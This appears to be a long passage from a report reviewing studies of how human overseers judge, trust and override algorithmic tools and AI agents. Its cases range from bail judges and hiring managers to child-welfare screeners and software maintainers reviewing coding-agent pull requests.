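People often judge AI as they would judge a person. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 questions from an international school maths test to ChatGPT and to human volunteers. ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and the volunteers 67 percent. Questions that were hard for people were no harder for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 other participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict a random person's. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80 percent right, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected it to do better on questions that people find easier. As a result, their predictions explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's performance across questions, compared with 39 percent for predictions about people. Participants also interpreted ChatGPT's individual answers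 as they would a person's, losing more confidence in it when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one.

A supervisor with this habit could know the agent's overall fault rate and still check the wrong files. She would study a complicated liability dispute and approve a simple burst-pipe claim without checking it, which would be sensible if a clerk had handled them. If the agent's errors had as little to do with human difficulty as ChatGPT's did on this test, she would find no more of them than by picking files at random.

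The same habit could later produce too much trust. Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that replaces workers with AI. In their model, a firm with this habit adopts AI too late because it underrates what the system can do on some tasks. Once it adopts the AI, it concludes that the system has more "ability" than people in general and uses it even for tasks that people do better.

Current models would make far fewer errors on school maths than ChatGPT did in that experiment, but people may still expect the remaining errors to be the ones a person would make.

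Their reactions to a track record seem to be less distorted. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, excluding the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 records, each showing eight outcomes that were successes or failures, and said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but some read that they came from an AI model predicting share prices, others from a human forecaster doing the same, and the rest from dice rolls. One randomly chosen answer earned 75 pence if it was right.

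Participants were about equally optimistic whatever the source, and typically counted on success in 12 of the 24 cases. The label had more effect on how much they learned from a record. Each mostly successful record had a mirror image in which every success became a failure. When the records came from a human, participants were 61 percentage points more likely to count on success after the mostly successful record than after its mirror image. The difference was 56 points for the AI and 30 for the dice. A simple comparison of the AI and human groups found no significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.19), but a regression that used every answer separately found a significant one.

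If the difference is real, a good record helps an AI slightly less than it helps a person, and a bad record also hurts it slightly less. This differs from the harsh reaction to a machine's errors that many readers inferred from the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Herold and colleagues can't determine which reaction was more accurate, because participants didn't know whether any two records came from the same forecaster.

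Before a final round, participants chose whether to see a record from an AI or from a human. About 82 percent of those who had seen the human's records chose the AI, as did 82 percent of those who had seen only dice, compared with about 57 percent of those who had seen the AI's records. Because of the mirror images, every source had been right exactly half the time, so people who had seen the AI's records had learned that it did no better than chance. Those who had seen a human do equally badly still expected the AI to do better.

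### Slow learning and the overseer's view of herself

Overseers usually learn about an agent one decision at a time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied this process in 240 Americans who worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct solution, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

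To work out how much each person should have learned, the researchers asked beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. Someone who expects a single answer to change little must hold their opinion firmly, as if they had already seen many answers. Biswas and colleagues expressed this firmness as a number of imagined past answers, *n*₀. By Bayes' rule, a person's belief should then change after answer number *t* by

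(*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*),

where *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is what the belief should have been before it. Suppose someone starts at 60 percent with an *n*₀ of 9. A right first answer should raise the estimate by 4 points, and a wrong one should lower it by 6.

Participants revised their estimates in the correct direction but only about half as far as they should have (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). In the example, the estimate would rise by 2 points or fall by 3. The 0.52 slope comes from 3,430 updates whose hypothetical answers passed strict consistency checks, and looser checks gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. Random error in the hypothetical answers would also lower the slope, so participants may have been somewhat more responsive than these figures imply.

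Beliefs also spilled over from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with about 3 points more. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same and failure at one task is some evidence about another. But carry-over can mislead, for example when an agent that fails at grammar is excellent with pictures. Slow learning and spillover both mean that a company could fix an agent's faults and see little change in how often overseers reject its work.

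These beliefs predicted whether people delegated. In a model that included both beliefs about the AI and confidence in oneself, 10 points more belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14 percent. Anyone who wants the right answer should compare the AI's accuracy with their own, so the effect of self-confidence isn't evidence of a taste against machines. But an auditor who asked only about the AI could mistake an overseer's confidence in herself for a dislike of the agent.

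In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were truthful, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. Some statements, for example, described a car accident, and the writer could have exaggerated the damage to get more from an insurer. Participants followed a detector that was 89 percent accurate more than one that was 54 percent accurate. But the more confident the AI was, the more their judgments differed from its own, especially when it called a statement a lie.

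Participants' changes either made the AI's judgments worse or had no effect. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to participants overestimating their skill at spotting lies. They also note that people usually assume others are honest, and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. A supervisor who won't accuse a claimant of lying based on an AI agent's judgment might be just as unwilling to do so based on a colleague's.

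### When experts combine evidence badly

Overseers can also misuse an AI system's advice without thinking badly of the system. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays and estimate the probability that a patient had certain abnormalities. The radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for only some of the cases, and likewise the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier that used only the X-ray, so it was far narrower than a current AI agent. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

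The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. They became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve their estimates.

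Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which radiologists make two errors. They give the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treat it as independent of their own even though both come largely from the same image. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80 percent. If it is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the answer should stay at 80 percent. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would multiply the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If she also gives the AI only half weight, she would reach 8 to 1, or 89 percent, which is still too high.

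But if the AI has noticed something else, its evidence is independent, so 94 percent would be correct and her 89 percent would be too low. The same rule makes her trust the AI too much in the first case and too little in the second. An auditor who saw only the second case might well accuse her of distrusting machines.

Few of the radiologists seem to have had a low opinion of the AI. In a survey afterwards, 16 percent thought it was inaccurate and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Rewards for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation either. However, Agarwal and colleagues never told the radiologists that the same probabilities came from a colleague, so doctors may give too little weight to any second opinion, or they may do this more with machines. The researchers also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned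 badly or reasoned well from a mistaken belief about how the AI works, in which case belief would still be part of the problem.

A supervisor who knew the agent's true fault rate could still make this kind of error. To avoid it, she would also need to know which evidence the agent had used, so that she didn't count the same plumber's bill twice.

### How much is belief and how much is taste?

None of these experiments combined paying overseers for accurate beliefs about both an AI agent and a human colleague, correcting those beliefs, and then observing the overseers' decisions, so they can't show how much distrust comes from belief and how much from taste. They do suggest that belief matters more when people's own money depends on the result, as it did for Germann and Merkle's investors. The best evidence for taste comes from decisions that affect someone else, as most oversight decisions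 do, but those findings conflict.

An auditor who corrects a supervisor's beliefs and then measures the unequal treatment that remains can mistake slow learning for taste, as with Omar and the plumbers' records. Suppose a supervisor approves 80 percent of a colleague's files and 60 percent of similar files from the agent, only because she thinks the agent is less reliable. The company shows her that the two are equally good. If she revised her belief half as far as she should, as Biswas's participants did, the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 10. An auditor might attribute the remaining 10 points to taste, but all of them would come from her belief that the agent is less reliable.

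Subtracting an overseer's estimates from the gap can also understate her taste-based distrust, if a dislike of machines has shaped those estimates. Correcting her beliefs is meant to expose such a dislike, but her behaviour may also stay the same because she thinks the facts she was given are wrong.

Overseers may also fear that one fault will spread across many of the agent's files, which can justify caution even when average fault rates are equal. Questions about averages don't measure this fear. Bohren and colleagues asked only for average scores because questions about how widely scores varied would have been harder to answer. An auditor who did the same would attribute such caution to taste.

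A company could rule out several of these explanations by asking the supervisor for her estimates again after the correction, and asking how likely she thinks the agent and the colleague each are to produce 50 faulty files in a month. If she gave the same answers for both, and was equally responsible for both, but still rejected more of the agent's files, taste would be a much more convincing explanation.

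## Records of people overriding algorithmic recommendations

When an overseer overrides an algorithm, the record usually contains both the algorithm's answer and the overseer's, so overrides are well suited to an outcome test. If a supervisor distrusts an agent because she has good information about its mistakes, the claims on which she overrides it should turn out better than if she had followed its advice. If they turn out worse, her overrides have made the office less accurate, whatever her motive.

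A supervisor who approves fewer claims than the agent recommends may see fewer faults because she is stricter. Suppose the agent ranks 100 claims by risk and she approves 80. Her approvals should be compared with the 80 claims that the agent ranks as safest. If she only wanted a stricter limit than the company's, she would approve those same 80 and have the same fault rate. If she instead rejects 8 of them and approves 8 that the agent ranks as riskier, any difference in faults comes from those 16 claims. She improves on the agent if, for example, 2 of the 8 riskier claims she approved are faulty and 3 of the 8 she rejected would have been.

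Most of the systems in the records below are prediction tools from before 2025 that turn facts from a file or questionnaire into a score. We can't infer the accuracy of current AI agents from theirs, so we can't use the records to determine how often people should override an agent. The method still applies to agents if they rank cases by risk and don't just recommend yes or no.

### Bail judges and a risk score

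*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, applies this comparison to 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case they received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, for the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detention for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest new-arrest score and release for the rest.

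The judges saw some facts that the tool didn't use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. They generally decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its advice switched from release to detention.

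Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is the problem of selective labels. Angelova and colleagues estimated these missing outcomes using the more lenient judges' cases, since the court assigned cases more or less at random within each shift. The same calculation would work in the insurance office. Suppose that, of the 80 claims in every 100 that the agent ranks as safest, one supervisor approves 80 percent and 3 percent of her approvals prove faulty, while a more lenient supervisor approves 90 percent and 4 percent prove faulty. A straight line through these two points reaches 5 percent at full approval, which is the estimated fault rate if the agent had approved all 80 itself. An auditor can compare this estimate with the fault rate of any supervisor who approves 80 percent of all claims.

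The 62 judges gave the researchers 62 points for each line. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 13.8 percent of those the tool recommended releasing. They repeated the calculation at other cut-offs to estimate how the tool would have done at each judge's own release rate. This method assumes that the line continues in the same direction where there are few judges to check it, but unlike the comparison of marginal decisions described earlier, it doesn't require a lenient judge to release everyone a strict judge would.

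About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be from about 42 to 97 percent. The comparison with the tool is more robust, since at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that.

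The judges' choices were poor enough that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 percent to an estimated 14.7 percent. But more defendants would have committed misconduct, about 15 in every 100 instead of about 13, because the judges released only 83 percent of them.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. This was not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise.

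### What separated the better judges

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify which ones were in the best 10 percent, so the researchers put every judge who had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool into a "low-skill" group and all the others into a "high-skill" group. The high-skill group may include some judges who were slightly worse than the tool, but its overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, compared with 3.5 points above for the low-skill group.

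The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores. The groups didn't differ detectably in experience, gender, race or politics. Past police work was the only background characteristic clearly related to performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using the same facts as the tool. The two models would have produced almost the same misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the difference probably lay in how they used information that the tool lacked. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much misconduct. They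 were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, which did predict it. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the low-skill judges gave more weight to race, and the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

The high-skill judges' results may also be partly due to the conditions they set for release. These judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. If these measures prevented misconduct, they account for some of the judges' advantage, and an auditor could mistake the measures' effect for good judgment about when to override. The same mistake is possible with a supervisor who corrects claims before approving them.

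### Why a bad override need not come from prejudice against the tool

Some of the judges' errors look like noise. After judges heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The effect soon faded, and the misconduct rate among released defendants hardly changed. Similarly, a supervisor who has just read about a large insurance fraud might reject a few sound claims that the agent recommended paying, regardless of her opinion of the agent.

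Other errors are consistent with mistaken beliefs. A judge who thinks that an out-of-state address makes someone much more likely to miss court will override the tool in good faith and do worse than it. This false belief about defendants implies a false belief about the tool, because the judge must think it has missed something important. Prejudice can also be against the defendant rather than the tool. After the violent cases, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

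A judge may also have aims that the misconduct rate doesn't capture. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. When they split the cases by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent did worse in every group. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the poor results either.

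Elections provide some evidence that other aims sometimes affect whether judges follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges presumably complied more because releasing someone against the tool's advice had become riskier for their careers, not because they trusted the tool more for a few weeks.

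A recommendation can change how much blame a person faces for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges are less liable if they follow the recommendation and the defendant reoffends. Agreement with a tool is therefore weak evidence of trust in it. An insurance supervisor who approves whatever an AI agent recommends may only want to reduce their own blame for mistakes.

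Distaste for the tool can't easily explain why some judges did worse than others, because both groups overrode it equally often and reacted alike when its advice changed. It could still have contributed to both groups' overrides. To find out, researchers would need to know how the judges treated the same advice from a person. The pretrial officers recommended departing from the tool in about 8 percent of cases, but nearly always towards detention and often because of facts the tool didn't use. Their advice was therefore too different from the tool's to serve as a comparison.

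### Hiring managers and merchants

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers at 15 companies that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the companies paid for weeks of training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. After a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25 percent longer.

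The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers departed from the test. Hiring a yellow applicant counted as one exception for every green applicant left unhired, and hiring a red applicant counted as one for every green or yellow left unhired. They divided each manager's total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of hires. For example, a manager with ten green and ten yellow applicants might hire three greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as seven exceptions because seven greens go unhired. The maximum is 40, which would result from hiring four yellows and none of the ten greens, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5 percent. The average rate was 22 percent.

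Overriding the test more often was associated with shorter stays among the workers hired. An override rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6 percent shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar groups of applicants. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have made better hires, or at least no worse ones. The researchers could measure output for about a quarter of the workers, and in that group they found no sign that these managers were giving up long stays to get faster workers.

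The companies' records didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely. They also compared the red applicants whom managers hired as exceptions with green and yellow applicants from the same group whom the company hired in a later month. Those hired later stayed 12 to 14 percent longer. This comparison may make the test look somewhat better than it is, because a manager eventually chose these applicants, and they may have been better than those who were never hired.

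Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. They don't say which, and their model can't separate the two because it combines a manager's preferences and errors in a single term. The bias may also have nothing to do with the test. A manager who thinks well of the test might still hire an applicant rated yellow because they enjoy the same sport.

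Both of these studies compare people who chose for themselves how often to override, whereas an experiment can vary their power to do so. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports such an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. It concludes that companies should reconsider how much this power is worth. According to a later study of child-welfare workers, the experiment also suggests that the effect of overrides differs between kinds of case, so a single average can hide which decisions people should keep and which they should leave to the tool.

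### A randomised trial where the tool did worse

People do not always perform worse than the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge saw a defendant's risk scores and the recommendation based on them. The judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The table uses counts from the paper's 2024 preprint, which cover 1,891 cases.

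| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 24.5 percent of cases after seeing its recommendation, and in 30.1 percent of cases without seeing it. Distrust of the recommendation cannot explain the disagreement in cases where the judge had not seen it, so most of the disagreement existed before the tool gave any advice. A company that wants to interpret its supervisors' overrides could likewise hide the agent's recommendation in a random sample of claims to learn how often the supervisors would have disagreed anyway.

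Random assignment also gets around the missing results. Let *R* be the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and then offend, *B* the share who get cash bail, and *Q* the unknown share who would offend if everyone got a signature bond. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who offends, or by demanding cash from someone who wouldn't have. Of the defendants with cash bail, *Q* − *R* would have offended, so the second kind of error has a share of *B* − (*Q* − *R*). The two errors add up to

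2*R* + *B* − *Q*.

*Q* is unknown, but it should be the same in both halves of the trial because defendants were assigned to them at random, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose a supervisor reviews claims, *Q* percent of which are faulty. Without the agent's advice, she rejects 20 percent of all claims and approves faulty ones amounting to 3 percent of the total. With the advice, she rejects 21 percent and approves faulty ones amounting to 2 percent of the total. Her error rate is 26 − *Q* percent without the advice and 25 − *Q* percent with it, so the advice has removed one error per 100 claims.

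In Dane County, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The trial never had the tool decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible values for how it compared with the judge. They still found that the tool alone would have done worse, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who wouldn't have offended. A large language model that they tried in the judge's place also did worse, but it dates from 2024 or earlier.

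This result need not contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, which removes any difference in strictness. In Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, whereas the judge demanded it in about 25 percent, and the consequences of that strictness counted against the tool in the trial. The Dane County tool might rank defendants by risk as well as the judge does and still make more errors because its threshold for recommending cash bail is too low. If so, the judge's overrides made up for the low threshold, and the county could have achieved much the same by raising it.

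### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The clearest record of people overriding a tool when it was wrong comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The tool flags a report if the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, and the screener then needs a supervisor's approval not to send it for investigation.

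A technical fault caused some of the tool's database queries to wrongly return zeros, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the errors let the researchers check whether screeners followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

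Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the true score was higher than the shown score, and about 30 percent otherwise. Their extra suspicion seems to have been justified. Among the investigated reports in that range, the county offered the family services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. A social worker makes that decision after visiting the family, so it isn't a perfect measure of who was right.

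The screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely after the tool's introduction than before, and a larger share of investigations led to services. The screeners gave the tool some weight in general and less when it was wrong, as we would expect if their distrust of individual recommendations was accurate.

It's less clear that the screeners were reacting to the errors themselves. In a later paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova point out that the errors weren't random. A false zero matters only where the true figure is higher, so the fault would mostly have affected families with a history in the records. Among reports with the same correct score, and after allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher if the displayed score had been too low. But once investigated, those reports also had nearly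 three times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so they were more serious than even the correct score suggested. The screeners may have responded to what they heard on the call and read in the files, without suspecting that the score was wrong.

An auditor has reason to care whether the screener noticed the error or just relied on better evidence, even though it makes no difference to a child at risk. A screener who didn't notice the error might have resisted a correct low score just as firmly if the call sounded alarming.

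Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. The 2020 paper reported that they investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, and cited this as a sign that they caught some of the errors. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than reports that rightly had no flag. Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. The evidence is weak because there were only 41 such reports, but it hints that the need for a supervisor's approval made screeners follow some bad advice. An insurer that required a second signature to reject an agent's recommendation might get fewer overrides, both justified and unjustified.

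The screeners' decisions also led to a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. The county investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of the others. If it had investigated the same number of reports strictly by score, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent. Screeners gave the score similar weight for both groups, so Fogliato and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the other information screeners considered.

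De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, but couldn't test, two reasons why the screeners coped so well with the fault. The screeners could still hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A claims supervisor who sees only the agent's summary of a file, and has never assessed a claim without one, would have neither advantage.

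## Records of how people review the work of coding agents

Judges, managers and call screeners overrode tools that produced a score or a recommendation, but a coding agent does the work itself. It writes a change to a program and submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers, the developers who look after its code, decide whether to merge it. People submit their changes to the same maintainers in the same form. If a merged change turns out to be faulty, a later pull request often repairs it. Public software projects are the best field record for studying distrust of agents, because the same reviewers judge changes from agents and from people, and some of the results become visible.

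### Disclosed and silent agents

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 requests, from January 2025 to May 2026, to change infrastructure code in 49,241 software projects hosted on GitHub. Infrastructure code consists of the files that software uses to set up servers, networks and access rights. A bad change can open a network to outsiders or run up a large bill.

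The researchers distinguished between people, simple automation bots (which mostly update version numbers), and two kinds of agent. A disclosed agent opens the request from its own account or has its signature on the request. A silent agent leaves traces only in the commits (the saved changes that make up a request), and the request comes from someone else's account.

| Source | Requests merged, all projects | Difference from human requests in the same project, for the same type of change |
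|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agents | 87.4% | −2.1 points (−3.4 to −0.8) |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | −8.4 points (−12.3 to −4.5) |

Across all projects, maintainers merged silent agents' requests more often than human ones, but within the same project they merged the agents' requests slightly less often. Developers tend to use silent agents in projects that accept more requests. Those projects merged 86.2 percent of human requests, while other projects merged 75.6 percent.

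Silent agents' requests did about as well as human ones for most types of change, including new infrastructure, extensions and fixes. They fell furthest behind on version upgrades, by nearly 12 points. But of the ten refused upgrades from silent agents that the researchers read, automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. Disclosed agents' requests did 6 to 12 points worse than human ones for every type except tests, where the estimate was too uncertain to be useful.

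Disclosed and silent agents also differ in supervision, so this apparent penalty for admitting that an agent did the work may partly reflect weaker supervision. A developer who submits an agent's code from their own account has had a chance to read, correct or discard it. When an agent opens its own request, the reviewer may be the first person to see the code. Barrak and colleagues mention both closer scrutiny and weaker supervision as possible explanations.

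Figures for individual agents suggest that supervision matters. Maintainers merged 86.6 percent of pull requests containing GitHub Copilot's work when a developer submitted them, but 70.3 percent when Copilot opened them. For Anthropic's Claude, the rates were about the same, at 88.3 and 89.8 percent. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies Claude Code as an agent that works through its operator's account, whereas Copilot has its own. Maintainers may therefore care less about the disclosure of an agent's involvement than about whether a person takes responsibility for the request. However, these are overall rates, and they may also reflect the kinds of project in which people use each agent.

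*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than other pull requests, even when the same developers submitted both. Those developers may have given the agent different tasks, or checked its work less carefully than their own.

### Was the agents' work equally good?

Barrak and colleagues compared the quality of the work by matching agent requests with human ones from the same project and period. They looked for six design flaws that may waste computing resources, such as oversized servers and logs that nobody deletes. In 2,645 pairs, 10.4 percent of agent requests and 10.3 percent of human requests introduced at least one of these flaws.

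The large shortfall in merges for disclosed agents may not come from prejudice or a false belief among reviewers, because it is unclear whether these agents' work was as good as people's. Only 351 of the pairs involved disclosed agents, and in those pairs 15.1 percent of agent requests and 13.1 percent of human ones introduced a flaw. The odds ratio was 1.23, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.96, so disclosed agents may have done slightly better than people or considerably worse.

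The six flaws also cover only a small part of what a reviewer cares about. A request can avoid all of them and still break the system, leave a security hole or solve a problem that nobody has. A flaw is also not always a mistake, because in a quarter of the confirmed cases there was a reason for the choice in the code or the project, such as a legal duty to keep logs for a year.

Maintainers expressed little open hostility to agents in their reasons for refusing requests. Two of the researchers read 60 refused agent requests, 30 of them from disclosed agents, and found only 4 refusals that explicitly concerned the use of an agent, all in the disclosed group. They could find no reason for 27 of the 60 refusals, so other maintainers may have had the same objection without writing it down. The sample also covered only upgrades, documentation and tests.

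Reviewers refuse many pull requests from coding agents for reasons other than the quality of the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 refused agent pull requests in popular projects. About 36 percent showed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass the project's tests. Another 31 percent were refused for workflow reasons, such as someone having already made the same change, and 33 percent had no visible reason.

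A maintainer may also be following a rule. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), project policies generally permit help from AI but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. A maintainer who refuses a request because no person will answer for it, or because the project bans agents altogether, may have nothing against agents. To classify the ban itself, an auditor would need to know the project's reasons. The ban would reflect a belief if the project expected poor code, a taste if it wanted its software to be the work of people, and neither if it wanted to avoid copyright problems.

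### Who needs someone else's approval?

Differences in who has permission to merge can by themselves create a gap between the merge rates of agents and humans. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 pull requests from agents, nearly all from the coding agent Devin, with 953 from humans to the same five projects in the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41 percent of the agent requests and 80 percent of the human ones. The following table splits these rates by whether someone other than the author had formally approved the request.

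| Out of every 100 requests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone else | 35 | 53 |
| Approved and merged | 33 | 51 |
| Merged without that approval | 8 | 29 |
| Merged in total | 41 | 80 |

The projects merged approved requests from agents and humans at nearly the same rate, 95 percent and 96 percent. More than half of the overall gap in merge rates comes from requests that nobody other than the author had approved. Human authors themselves merged about 25 of the 29 in the table. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39 percent for agents and 35 percent for people.

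None of this proves that reviewers treated agents and people equally. Reviewers judge a request when they decide whether to approve it, so they could be very strict with agents at that step and still merge everything they approved. The 39 and 35 percent also aren't a fair comparison, because people had merged another 45 percent of their requests themselves, and no one else could then merge those.

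Approval rates are also hard to compare, since people who can merge their own work often don't ask for approval. In the project airbyte, other people approved 17 of 162 human requests and 72 of 169 agent requests. The humans merged 136 of their unapproved requests themselves, so the gap is weak evidence of a preference for agents. In crewAI the pattern was reversed, with approval for 205 of 284 human requests and 31 of 283 agent requests.

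One case in crewAI comes close to an experiment that changes only the author's label. Devin opened a request to delete two lines that, by its description, duplicated some of the text sent to a language model. Nobody approved it, and after eight days Devin closed it for inactivity. Four weeks later a developer opened a request to delete the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The same thing happened to two other performance fixes by agents in the project.

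The deletion was evidently worth making, so the agent's request deserved better, but it isn't clear that anyone judged it. The only response came two minutes after Devin opened the request, when a maintainer's account posted an automated review by AI agents. Such reviews appeared on 220 of the 283 agent requests in crewAI, and on 162 of those they were the only comment from anyone but the author. A developer can ask a colleague to review a request, but an agent's request may just sit in the queue. The record looks the same whether a maintainer ignores agents out of dislike or never gets round to reading their requests.

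### An outcome test on merged requests

Later repairs can be used to test the maintainers' standards. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) checked whether merged requests needed a fix within 30 days. They looked for later fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then had an AI judge decide whether each fix repaired a fault in the earlier change. A person checked a sample of the repairs the judge identified and confirmed about 90 percent of them.

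In popular projects in the first half of 2025, 3.68 percent of merged agent requests (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34 percent of merged human requests (95 of 4,063). In projects with both kinds of request, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

In an outcome test, fewer faults in agents' borderline work would indicate a stricter standard for agents. Merged agent requests needed more repairs, which is weak evidence that maintainers were no stricter with agents, or even more lenient. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report the figures but don't draw this conclusion.

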